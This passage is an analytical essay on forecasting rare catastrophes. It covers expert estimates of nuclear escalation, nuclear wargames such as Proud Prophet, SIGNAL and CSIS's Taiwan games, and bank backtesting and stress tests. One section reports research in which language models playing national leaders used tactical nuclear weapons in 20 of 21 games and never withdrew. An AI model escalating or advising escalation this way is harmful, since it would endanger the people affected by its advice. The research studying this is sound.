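Each expert had to give five probabilities, one for each step from one threshold to the next. They could also give up to ten more for jumps that skipped one or more thresholds, such as from a nuclear alert straight to a strike on a US state. They discussed how each step might happen but didn't share their numbers, so that nobody would anchor on anyone else's.

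### How small disagreements multiply

Write p₀₁ for the probability of going from threshold 0 to threshold 1, and so on. If a crisis cannot skip a threshold, the probability that it ends in all-out war, meaning threshold 5, is

P(all-out war) = p₀₁ × p₁₂ × p₂₃ × p₃₄ × p₄₅

If one expert gives each of the five steps a probability of 10 percent and another gives each step 1 percent, their estimates for the whole sequence are 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, and 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. The tenfold difference on each step becomes a 100,000-fold difference in the result, and even a twofold difference on each step would become a 32-fold difference.

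The actual answers were much further apart than that. For one of the China scenarios, estimates of the probability of all-out war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, the average wait for an all-out nuclear war would be 11 seconds by one participant's figures and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Multiplying the steps together explains only part of this gap, because twenty orders of magnitude spread evenly over five steps is still a factor of 10,000 per step. If neither participant allowed for jumps, the first put the average step at about 62 percent and the second at about 1 in 15,000. These are the two most extreme answers, and the Carnegie researchers caution that there is probably no real difference between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in a quadrillion, since both mean the person has dismissed the possibility. They therefore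 measured the spread between the 15th and 85th percentiles, but it still covered many orders of magnitude and was too wide to show whether crises with North Korea, Russia or China were the most dangerous.

Even forecasters with excellent records can disagree widely. In March 2022, eight of them estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

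### Where the simple product fails

A crisis may skip thresholds, so there are 16 possible routes from the opening scenario to a strike on a US state, and the total probability is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose the two experts above, who estimated 10 percent and 1 percent for each step, also agree on a one-in-a-million chance that the adversary strikes a US state straight from the opening scenario. The first expert's total rises from 10 to 11 in a million, and the second's rises from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in a million. Their totals now differ by a factor of about 11 instead of 100,000, although neither expert has changed their estimate for any of the five steps.

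When each step is unlikely, a tiny chance of a jump that skips steps can matter more than the whole chain. The Carnegie researchers made estimates for jumps optional because they worried that 15 estimates for each scenario would be unmanageable. They accept that this may have biased participants towards the step-by-step route. A participant who left a jump blank in effect gave it a probability of zero.

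Multiplying the estimates also gives the wrong answer if the experts ignore what the earlier steps would have revealed about the leaders. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the leaders on both sides are cautious and take each step with a probability of 1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that they are reckless and take each step with a probability of 50 percent. The average chance of a step is then 5.9 percent, and multiplying that figure across five steps gives a chance of about 1 in 1.4 million that all five happen. The correct answer is about 1 in 320, and nearly all of it comes from the reckless leaders. Once the first step has happened, the leaders are probably reckless, and the chance of the second step rises to about 43 percent.

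The product of the estimates is correct only if each one is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. This is difficult to do in a one-day workshop. Some Carnegie participants did not know what a conditional probability was when they arrived, and some still struggled after practising.

### What the participants agreed on

In about two thirds of cases, participants were optimistic that escalation could be controlled after first use. By their estimates, the crisis was most likely to end with the adversary using nuclear weapons in the region, less likely to end with American use, and least likely to reach a US state. In another 19 percent of cases, the estimates implied that the adversary was more willing than the United States to take nuclear risks, and in 10 percent they implied the reverse.

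This supports Kahn and Brodie less than it appears to. Someone who gives those three endings 40, 35 and 25 percent counts as an optimist, despite expecting one nuclear conflict in four to reach American soil. The definition of nuclear use also included any detonation outside a state's own territory, even a test in a remote place. Participants generally thought that a test or demonstration was the most likely form of first use, and that the United States would probably not answer one with a nuclear weapon. Much of their optimism may therefore be about tests or demonstrations that kill nobody.

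The participants were also oddly sure of how an all-out war would come about, though most of them stressed in discussion that escalation was unpredictable. On average, they gave their favourite route a probability of 0.70 to 0.75. If all 16 routes were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 0.06. But they disagreed about which route was most likely, with at least five different favourites in every scenario and as many as eight in some. In one of the North Korea scenarios, one participant gave a probability of 0.99999 to a direct jump from the opening crisis to a strike on a US state, while another was certain that all-out war would come by crossing every threshold in turn.

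The Carnegie researchers found that field of expertise made no difference to the estimates, whereas in earlier studies subject experts had been more pessimistic than skilled forecasters. A government therefore could not have narrowed the range by consulting only the nuclear specialists or only the forecasters.

Readers can easily miss this kind of disagreement when a study publishes one pooled figure. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) used expert workshops to estimate a 1.3 percent chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030. The estimate is 3.4 percent if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and 1.1 percent if it does not. If China takes control of Taiwan, the chance of such a deployment rises to 38 percent and the chance of an exchange to 2.0 percent.

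In this model, a war over Taiwan seems to raise the nuclear risk only by making an American deployment more likely, since a 38 percent chance of facing the 3.4 percent risk and a 62 percent chance of facing the 1.1 percent risk add up to 2.0 percent. If China conquered Taiwan and no deployment followed, the risk would stay at 1.1 percent. That is hard to believe, and readers couldn't spot this assumption from the headline figure. The Carnegie researchers recommend rounding such estimates to one significant figure or the nearest order of magnitude, and publishing the uncertainty with them.

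### Scoring the experts

One way to handle disagreement is to give more weight to experts who have shown that they estimate well. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed the best-known method for this. The experts first answer *seed questions* from their own field, whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not. For each quantity, they give three numbers that they believe the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of being below, respectively.

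Over 20 seed questions, the true value should fall outside a good expert's outer numbers about twice. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with one miss at each end and the other 18 true values split evenly around the middle number scores 1. An expert with four misses at each end and the other 12 split evenly scores about 0.006. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can avoid misses by giving uselessly wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

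In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies by holding back some of the seed questions. The weighted experts beat a plain average in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combines calibration with narrowness. Their advantage came from giving narrower ranges, though the plain average was better calibrated on the questions held back.

Seismologists also use formal expert panels, but usually without seed questions. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States, where large earthquakes are rare, and got very different averages for the same sites. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee reported in 1997 that much of the difference came from how the two studies had collected and combined expert judgements. In the Livermore study,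 one expert with unusual views on ground shaking strongly affected the average.

The committee proposed a procedure that seismologists still use in revised form. The experts start from the same data. Some argue for particular models, while others have to evaluate all the models and defend the weight they give to each. The organisers are responsible for a final distribution that covers the full range of technically defensible views, and they do not try to force a consensus. A large study takes years, compared with one day for a Carnegie workshop.

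Even a careful panel can misjudge very rare events. A 1998 study for the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada estimated a small yearly probability of shaking stronger than any instrument had recorded. Researchers later found balanced boulders still standing and old rock layers intact, which suggested that the estimates for the rarest shaking were too high. Nuclear strategists have no comparable physical evidence to check their estimates against.

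### Can questions about ordinary crises test judgement about nuclear war?

Organisers could write good seed questions for the lower thresholds, because border clashes have killed hundreds of people and governments have put nuclear forces on alert, as the United States did in 1962 and 1973. Questions about the step from an alert to nuclear use are much less helpful, because the answer has always been no. The last two steps have no cases, since no state has ever used a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed opponent.

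Overconfidence may well carry over between subjects. Someone whose 90 percent ranges for troop movements miss half the true values will probably do no better on nuclear war. Seed questions might therefore at least remove some of the wildest estimates.

But experts may have to judge different things after the first use of a nuclear weapon. The Carnegie researchers describe one participant whose four North Korea scenarios unfolded differently until someone used a nuclear weapon, and identically afterwards. Another participant gave three of the four scenarios almost the same path before first use and expected important differences after it. If the first participant is right, skill at judging the original crisis may not help much in predicting what happens after first use.

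Such tiny probabilities are also hard to support with evidence. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 300,000 crises without an all-out war to support a claim that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 per crisis. Peter and Josh, two commenters in an online exchange about nuclear forecasts, ask for methods of forecasting rare events to be tried on the most similar real cases. This is sensible for the first two steps. For the steps after first use, weights based on seed questions would depend on an untested assumption and might make the estimates look better supported than they are.

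### Using the estimates to choose where to act

Experts who disagree widely about the total risk can still agree on which step is most worth preventing. The Carnegie researchers calculated how much the probability of all-out war would fall if each step became 1 percent less likely than the expert had estimated. In a strict chain, where no step can be skipped, it always falls by 1 percent, so no step stands out. If steps can be skipped, the drop depends on the share of the total probability that passes through each step. If 80 percent passes through American nuclear use followed by a strike on a US state, making that step 1 percent less likely lowers the total by 0.8 percent, whether the total is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 billion.

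The rankings were fairly similar across the three workshops. On average, the most valuable steps to prevent were those from American nuclear use to a strike on a US state, from regional use to American use, and from a nuclear alert to regional use. This is partly because many participants expected a war to cross the highest thresholds in order. But when the researchers told participants which step mattered most in their own estimates and asked for a practical way to make it less likely, participants often struggled to think of one.

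It may be better to focus on stopping the adversary from putting its nuclear forces on alert early in a crisis. The participants' estimates implied that if an alert came, there was a 40 to 45 percent chance that fewer than 100 people would have died by then. Alerts have happened before, so governments know more about how they come about and can check some of their ideas for preventing them.

But a government can't use a ranking alone to decide how much risk to accept. An essay published by Metaculus considers a Ukrainian attempt to recapture Crimea. Someone who thinks this carries a 0.01 percent chance of Russian nuclear use could reasonably support arming Ukraine for it, while someone who thinks the chance is 10 percent could reasonably refuse. The Carnegie estimates vary too widely for a government to choose between such figures. The researchers advise leaders to ask for the individual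 estimates behind any consensus forecast, and for the route to nuclear use that each adviser thinks most likely. The individual estimates behind the 50 percent figure for Kherson would have shown whether the analysts all thought the odds were about even, or whether half had said 10 percent and half 90 percent.

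## Wargames that stage the first nuclear use

In a wargame, people play the leaders of countries in an invented crisis and decide what to do. The organisers can write a nuclear attack into the scenario, so they don't have to wait for one to happen. They can also rerun the crisis with new players, or change one condition, such as the weapons each side has, and see whether the players decide differently.

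Most wargames make little use of this freedom. In a seminar game, experts talk through a scenario while a control team rules on the results of their moves. Organisers almost never repeat such a game from the same starting point (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, 2022), so nobody can tell whether another group would have made the same moves. In an experimental game, the organisers assign players at random to a treatment group or a control group, hold everything else constant and run the game many times. This requires simple rules, which make the game less like a real crisis.

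### Berlin and Proud Prophet

In Schelling's 1961 games on Berlin, American officials had to respond to events such as an East German uprising or Polish sabotage against Soviet troops moving into East Germany. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser who took part, remembered a game in which West German police rushed to help rebels in East Berlin. As controller, Schelling kept introducing new events, but the players calmed the crisis whatever he did. He said afterwards that he was most impressed by how hard it was to keep a crisis going.

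These games are decent evidence that officials look for a way out of a crisis. Some of the players worked for the government that was handling the real crisis, and they resisted a controller who was pushing them to escalate. But because the players calmed each crisis before it became a nuclear war, the games provide no evidence about what would follow a first use.

Proud Prophet, a secret American game held in 1983, went much further. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* relays an account by William Langewiesche in the *New York Times*. The game lasted several days, and Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger took part. The Soviet side attacked in Germany with chemical and biological weapons, and NATO answered with small nuclear weapons, hoping to control escalation. The Soviet side then escalated slightly, NATO responded, and the exchanges grew until Paris, London, Brussels and every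 major German and Polish city were destroyed. Both sides had deliberately spared European Russia and the continental United States, but the game's death toll already exceeded that of the Second World War. The players had become genuinely angry, and neither side would consider surrender.

Proud Prophet is a counterexample to any claim that limited nuclear use reliably stays limited, at least among players like these. It was run only once, and no second group faced the same attack without small nuclear weapons, so it cannot show how often such players would lose control. The Pentagon has released only part of the record, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the escalation came from the players' choices and how much from the control team's rulings.

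Lawyers, Guns & Money draws the stronger lesson that actions on the battlefield cannot control nuclear escalation once it starts. The Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*, published in January 2026, reaches the opposite view from a more recent exercise. In that exercise, the United States and China fight over Taiwan in 2030, and the designers introduced nuclear escalation three weeks into the war. The organisers concluded that the two sides could keep it below a large-scale strategic exchange. A single exercise is no better a basis for this conclusion than Proud Prophet is for the opposite one, though the organisers called their results "strong directional evidence".

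### Do smaller weapons lower the threshold?

Strategists have argued since the 1950s about whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. Some think these weapons strengthen deterrence because an enemy is more likely to believe a threat to use them. Others fear leaders will be too tempted to use them. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions built a game called SIGNAL to test these claims.

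Three players compete online over five rounds for infrastructure, resources and secure territory on a map of hexagons. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, and Orange has only conventional ones. In the control games, Green and Purple have high-yield weapons, each of which permanently destroys six hexagons. In the treatment games, they also have two kinds of "tailored" weapon. One is a precise low-yield weapon that destroys one hexagon, and the other uses an electromagnetic pulse to disable the infrastructure on one hexagon. Many players came from a Berkeley research laboratory's pool of volunteers or from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

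Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, compared 209 control games with 216 treatment games. They fitted the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.981 + 0.021 × T

where p is the probability that somebody uses a nuclear weapon during the game, and T is 1 if the players have tailored weapons and 0 if they do not. This puts p at 72.7 percent without tailored weapons and 73.1 percent with them. The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. But the standard error on the 0.021 is 0.218, so if the rate without tailored weapons is 73 percent, the rate with them could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 81 percent. The experiment counts against a very large effect and leaves room for a moderate one.

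The article nevertheless concludes that there is "limited support" for the claim that tailored weapons make nuclear use more likely. *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, a later presentation of the same research (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023), reports no statistically significant difference in nuclear use. It lists 210 control games instead of 209, but one extra game could not explain the different conclusions.

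This is because the article's conclusion also draws on a survey, while the presentation's statement covers only the game. Reddie and Goldblum asked 208 people to advise a leader in a written crisis similar to those in the game. By their coefficients, about 33 percent of those with only high-yield weapons recommended using one, compared with 64 percent of those who also had tailored weapons, a statistically significant difference. The article also treats small, statistically insignificant differences in the game as signs that tailored weapons made nuclear use more likely, which makes the game and the survey seem to agree more than they do.

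The survey result may partly reflect the choices offered, since respondents could recommend as many options as they liked and those with tailored weapons had more nuclear options. The share who ranked a nuclear option first rose only from about 9 to 15 percent, which could be due to chance. The game is probably the better test, because players who used a nuclear weapon there usually faced an opponent who could retaliate.

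The exception was the final round, when players knew that nobody could retaliate. Without that round, nuclear use falls to about 61 percent in the control games and 66 percent in the treatment games, and the difference is still not significant. Players used nuclear weapons more readily when the game was about to end, so their threshold for nuclear use is a poor model of a president's.

Reinhardt and colleagues suggest that tailored weapons may have made little difference because both sides always had the same arsenal, or because having nuclear weapons at all matters more than their type. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, since in no game did only one side have tailored weapons. In the presentation, they also report that games with early nuclear use tended to have more of it later. This result is relevant to what would follow first use, but the researchers label it preliminary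 and for illustration only. It may also mean that some players were more aggressive from the start.

### Who strikes when command systems can fail?

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used more realistic roles and a simpler contest. They divided 580 players into 115 teams, usually of four to six people, and asked each team to act as a national cabinet. More than half the players described themselves as senior professionals. Teams faced no live opponent, and nobody ruled on the results of their decisions. Every team wrote a plan for the same two scenarios, so the researchers could compare the teams' responses.

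In the first scenario, a neighbouring nuclear power stirs up an uprising in a disputed region and declares the region its own. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers striking first. The researchers randomly varied whether a team had a cyberweapon very likely to disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether the enemy had one that could do the same to the team's.

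| Team has the cyberweapon | Enemy has the cyberweapon | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Teams that used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 41% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 38% | 11% |
| No | Yes | 28% | 0% |
| No | No | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 percent of teams did so in the second. Many theorists had expected the opposite, that a state afraid of losing control of its nuclear weapons would use them while it still could. Vulnerable teams often held back because they doubted that their weapons would work, and none of them cited fear for the command system as a reason for nuclear use in their written plans. Teams with a cyberweapon of their own were more confident and often combined it with conventional attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

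If the four groups were about equal in size, around nine teams used nuclear weapons, all from the half that had a cyberweapon. If having one made no difference, the probability of this would be (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512, so the cyberweapon probably did matter. The difference between 21 and 11 percent is only about three teams, too few to show that an enemy cyberweapon made nuclear use less likely.

Teams also planned moves that the researchers had not given them. In the second scenario, just over 30 percent of the teams without a cyberweapon included one in their plans anyway. Some vulnerable teams handed launch authority to lower-level commanders or automated it. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a successful attack on the command system, even if the enemy had used no nuclear weapons. A successful cyberattack could then start a nuclear war without any national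 leader choosing to start one.

The researchers deliberately made the game's cyberweapon unrealistically effective so that, if it had no effect on decisions, they could rule out weakness as the reason. A real cabinet would have more reason to doubt that such a weapon would work, and that doubt might remove much of the confidence behind the aggressive plans.

### Fifteen wars over Taiwan

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 15 times, a method between a seminar game and an experiment. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian 2024) reports that the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule in China. American diplomacy did much more than nuclear threats to dissuade the Chinese teams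 from using nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, America's larger arsenal did not affect the Chinese teams' calculations about deterrence.

Chinese forces withdrew from Taiwan in five of the 15 games (Taipei Times 2024, citing the *Financial Times*), and three games ended in general nuclear war (Lawyers, Guns & Money). An earlier version of the game, which did not allow nuclear weapons, had produced a decisive American victory. The researchers concluded from the nuclear version that favourable outcomes were still possible after nuclear use, but complete victory was not. Some of the confidence that planners could take from the earlier version therefore depended on a ban on nuclear weapons that Chinese leaders would not have to follow.

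Taipei Times notes that the game did not measure how likely nuclear use was, so three general wars in 15 games do not imply a 20 percent risk. Even if the games were independent trials of a real war, which they are not, the 95 percent range around that figure would run from about 4 to 48 percent. The researchers wanted to know which conditions would put commanders under pressure to use nuclear weapons. Seeing the same pressure with different players is better evidence of those conditions than any single game could provide.

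### Language models as players

Language models can now play such games without human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The program gave them 30 options based on Kahn's ladder, presented as descriptions without numbers. Occasionally it replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one and told only that model that this was an accident.

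*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95 percent) and strategic nuclear threats in 16 (76 percent). No model chose to give in or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. The games ran to 329 turns in total, so accidents may have pushed some across the nuclear threshold.

The models also behaved differently under a deadline. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three open-ended games and lost all three that had a time limit. Payne describes one model as apparently passive in open-ended games but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. This resembles the final-round effect in SIGNAL. But Payne's deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the change.

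Panda and Reddie (Reddie also worked on SIGNAL) object to treating these games as evidence about human wars. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgement, including the reasons players give when they discuss the game afterwards, whereas games between language models provide data on language models. They suspect that the models escalate partly because their training texts contain a great deal about threats and resolve, and much less about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials discuss their doubts in private. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training otherwise identical models on different texts about nuclear strategy.

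There is less disagreement on the main point than the headlines suggested. Payne also thinks that researchers need to calibrate such simulations against human reasoning, and cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The 95 percent figure therefore should not change anyone's estimate of what Putin or Xi would do, but it would matter to a government that planned to use one of these models as an adviser in a crisis.

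### No real case to check against

Somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73 percent of the SIGNAL games, in 9 percent of the plans for the second cyber scenario and in 95 percent of Payne's games. Averaging these figures would be meaningless because the players, rules and scenarios were so different. Nuclear-armed states have also never fought a war in which one of them used a nuclear weapon, so there is no real case to show which game came closest. Reddie and Goldblum ran their survey because they had almost no real cases to check SIGNAL against. When the survey and the game gave different results, they had no outside evidence to show which was right.

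Players have nothing real to lose. A Mechanical Turk worker who destroys six hexagons kills nobody, which probably makes nuclear use more common in SIGNAL than it would be among real leaders. But artificial settings can also encourage restraint. In the cyber game, one team removed its own head of government for pushing to use nuclear weapons, which is much easier to do to a fellow player than to a president. Schneider and colleagues quote Schelling's observation that players came to see his games as real, or as something that could be. The anger in Proud Prophet supports this, but no player has had to make a decision while believing that a missile might be about to kill their family.

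Designers also influence the result. Organisers have often stretched a scenario to reach nuclear use because their clients wanted to study it, so the first use in those games is no evidence of how likely nuclear use is. Reddie and Goldblum note that a number of traditional games instead stop as soon as somebody uses a nuclear weapon, before they can test theories about what follows.

Repeating a game does not remove a bias built into its design. Suppose one theory says that 80 percent of wars would become all-out after a first use, while its rival says 20 percent, and both start with a credence of 50 percent. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance that the game is a fair test, and a 50 percent chance that its design forces every run to end in all-out war. If one run ends that way, credence in the first theory rises to

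(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) / [(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5)] = 0.9 / 1.5 = 60 percent

If ten runs in a row end that way, credence in the first theory is only about 53 percent. Even under that theory, some of the ten wars should have stayed limited, so an unbroken series mostly suggests that the design forced the result. The yearly American wargame that reportedly always ends in full-scale escalation is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, unless its organisers can show that players had a real chance to stop.

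A comparison between groups can be informative even if the overall rate of nuclear use is wrong. If the lack of real stakes makes every team equally bolder, it cannot explain why only teams with a cyberweapon used nuclear weapons. But the size of the difference may not be the same in a real crisis, and even its direction might change if real leaders react to cyberweapons differently. There is some reason to expect the direction to hold, because the result fits a theory about overconfidence that researchers can also examine in other military decisions.

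Even a single team's play can reveal dangers that planners have overlooked. A government that has given little thought to what its commanders would do after a cyberattack on their communications could reasonably review their orders because of one team's plan. It would not need to know how often real cabinets would write the same plan, which the game could not show.

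## Testing financial crisis models between crises

Banks can check one of their risk models against actual losses every working day, whereas wargame designers have no real nuclear crisis to compare their games with. A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies estimates its *value at risk*, a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only a small fraction of days. If its value at risk is $10 million at the 99 percent level, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on 1 percent of trading days, or two or three days a year. *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing* (Berkowitz, 1999) points out that calculating value at risk amounts to estimating one percentile of the possible returns.

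In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a *backtest* that compares these models' forecasts with recorded outcomes. The bank counts how often its losses exceeded the limit in the last 250 trading days. Up to 4 exceedances put the model in the green zone, 5 to 9 in the yellow zone, and 10 or more in the red zone. Supervisors can raise the bank's capital requirement after a yellow result, and they presume the model is wrong after a red one.

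### What a green result is worth

If losses exceed the limit with probability p each day, and the days are independent, the probability of a green result is

P(green) = Σ C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 4

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250.

| How often losses really exceed the limit | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of days | 89% | 11% | under 0.1% |
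| 2% of days | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% of days | 13% | 65% | 22% |

A model that is wrong by a factor of two still gets a green result 44 percent of the time. If a supervisor initially thinks a model is equally likely to be right or wrong by that factor, a green result should raise their confidence that it is right from 50 to only 67 percent. Several green years in a row would be much stronger evidence, but by then the bank may hold different assets.

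The backtest provides far less information than this about a crisis that comes once a decade. If two models disagree only about such a crisis, a green result in the nine years out of ten without one doesn't help choose between them. The test also doesn't measure the size of the losses. A bank that exceeds a $10 million limit on three days gets the same green result whether it loses $11 million or $1 billion each time.

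Losses above the limit also tend to cluster. Berkowitz and James O'Brien examined six large American banks between 1998 and early 2000. Most exceeded their limits less often than expected, but the losses could then be far above the limit, and many came within a few weeks of Russia's default in August 1998. The Basel Committee has since moved to setting capital by the average loss beyond a limit, which accounts for the size of the losses, though its backtest still counts the days on which losses exceed a limit. The average is harder to estimate because a calm year has very few such days.

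### Borrowing crises from other countries

Most countries have had only one or two banking crises in the past half-century, too few to fit a model to. Researchers therefore combine data from many countries, much as seismologists combine regions, and assume that crises come about in roughly the same way everywhere. In a 2012 paper, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor used data on 14 countries from 1870 to 2008, which included 79 major banking crises. They found that a crisis was more likely after several years of fast growth in bank lending.

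An *early-warning model* turns a pattern like this into an alarm that goes off when an indicator, such as lending relative to the size of the economy, passes a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer crises but raises more false alarms. In an invented set of 1,000 yearly records from different countries, 40 come from just before a crisis. With a low threshold, the alarm goes off in 30 of those 40 years and in 192 quiet ones, so only 14 percent of alarms are right. With a high threshold, it goes off in 16 of the 40 years and in 38 quiet ones, so 30 percent are right. The low threshold catches 14 more crises but raises 154 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if missing a crisis does more than 11 times as much harm as a false alarm.

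Using data on 42 countries since 1950, Robin Greenwood and colleagues found that when lending and asset prices had both grown rapidly for three years, the chance of a crisis within the next three years was about 40 percent, against about 7 percent in normal times. Such rapid growth is a useful warning sign, even though in most cases no crisis followed within three years.

Researchers can make any crisis model look good by choosing its indicators and thresholds after seeing the crises. A fairer test is to fit the model to earlier years and try it on later ones. Schularick and Taylor did this, and scored their model by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen crisis year a higher risk than a randomly chosen quiet year. A coin toss would score 50 percent. Their model scored about 65 percent on the later years, lower than its score on the years used to fit it.

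The 2008 crisis gave researchers new cases to study. Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel looked at more than 60 possible causes in 107 countries and could not link most of them to how badly each country suffered. This made them sceptical of early-warning models, which have to predict the date of a crisis as well as the country. Jeffrey Frankel and George Saravelos measured the damage differently and found that countries with large foreign currency reserves had suffered less. The disagreement suggests that an early-warning model's record depends partly on how its users define a crisis, much as the count of nuclear crises depends on which incidents are included.

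Acting on a model's warning can also make the model look less accurate. If a government restrains lending in response and avoids a crisis, the warning counts as a false alarm in the record.

### Would stress tests have been severe enough?

Early-warning models estimate how likely a trigger is, P(trigger), while stress tests examine what banks would lose in a given slump, P(result | trigger). In *Macro stress tests and crises* (2009), Alfaro and Drehmann asked whether simple stress tests would have been useful before past banking crises. The question was worth asking because more than a third of the countries they studied had published stress test results under an International Monetary Fund programme between 2005 and early 2007, and nearly all of those tests had found the banks robust.

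Alfaro and Drehmann collected 43 banking crises in 30 countries since 1974. For each one they fitted a model of economic growth, using only data from before that crisis. In its simplest form the model is

g(t) = a + b × g(t − 1) + e(t)

where g(t) is growth in quarter t, a and b are constants, and e(t) is the part of growth that the model failed to forecast. For the stress scenario they took the worst forecast error in the country's own record and applied it to the model a year before the crisis. They then compared the resulting fall in growth with the fall that really came.

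| Crises | Number | Scenario milder than the real event |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| Started before 2007 | 32 | 56% |
| Started in 2007 or 2008 | 11 | 100% |
| After three years of growth averaging over 2% | 29 | 83% |
| After three years of growth averaging under 2% | 14 | 36% |

The scenarios did worst in economies that were growing well, where a warning would have been most valuable. This is a serious problem for anyone who bases scenarios on a country's own past, because a long boom provides few bad quarters to draw on. The 11 failures of 2007 and 2008 are not 11 independent pieces of evidence, since the same global crisis hit all of those countries. In the earlier crises, the scenarios were too mild in only slightly more than half of cases.

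Scenarios also failed for reasons other than mildness. Alfaro and Drehmann found that the economy was weak before only just over half of the crises, although stress tests generally assume that a weak economy causes trouble at the banks. In 28 of the 43 cases, the relation they had estimated stopped holding around the time of the crisis, so even a scenario of the right severity could have produced the wrong losses. Before August 2007, the gap between two short-term interest rates at which banks lend had stayed between 0.10 and 0.15 percentage points. It later rose above 3 points, which would have seemed absurd if a tester had proposed it beforehand.

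The study has its own limits. Its model includes only economic growth, which falls during a crisis partly because of the crisis itself, whereas a stress test usually starts from an outside shock. The study also covers only countries that had crises. Harsher scenarios would have matched more of those crises, but the study cannot show how often they would have exaggerated the danger in countries that had none.

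One remedy is to use a longer historical record. Alfaro and Drehmann mention work by Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, who found that the crisis looked extreme against the previous ten years but not against British growth since 1857 or share prices since 1693. But the tester then has to treat Victorian banks as evidence about modern ones. Alfaro and Drehmann suggest starting instead from new products that are growing fast and businesses where banks earn unusually large profits. This requires judgement, but it does not limit the tester to disasters that have already happened.

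### Which banks would do the most damage?

Supervisors also want to know which banks would make a crisis worse. Few large banks have failed, so researchers try to infer this from share prices. Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle devised SRISK, an estimate of how much capital a bank would lack after a severe fall in the stock market:

SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × (1 − L) × W

D is the bank's debt, W is the market value of its shares, k is the fraction of its assets that it should fund with its own capital, often 8 percent, and L is the fraction of their value that the shares would lose in the crisis. A bank with $900 billion of debt, shares worth $100 billion and an L of 50 percent would be short of capital by $26 billion (0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 0.5 × 100).

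L, the fraction of its share value a bank would lose in a crisis, is hard to estimate because the trigger, often defined as a 40 percent fall in the market within six months, has happened so rarely that researchers have to extrapolate from milder falls. A common shortcut takes m, the average fall in the bank's shares on days when the market drops by more than 2 percent, and sets L = 1 − e^(−18m). If the shares lose 4 percent on such days, L is about 51 percent. Researchers can check m against many days of data, but they have hardly any crises against which to check the factor of 18.

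Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier developed CoVaR, the value at risk of the whole financial system when one bank is in distress. Subtracting the system's value at risk when that bank is in its usual state shows how much higher the system's risk tends to be when the bank is struggling. The bank need not be the cause, because a common shock could hurt both.

The crisis of 2007 to 2009 gave researchers a chance to check these measures, though mostly in hindsight. Brownlees and Engle calculated that Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns, Morgan Stanley and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac already ranked among the largest contributors to SRISK in early 2005, but they designed the measure after learning which firms had got into trouble. Adrian and Brunnermeier reported that a forward-looking version of their measure from the end of 2006 would have predicted over a third of the variation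 in CoVaR during the crisis. This compares CoVaR with later CoVaR, which is an easier test than comparing it with actual failures.

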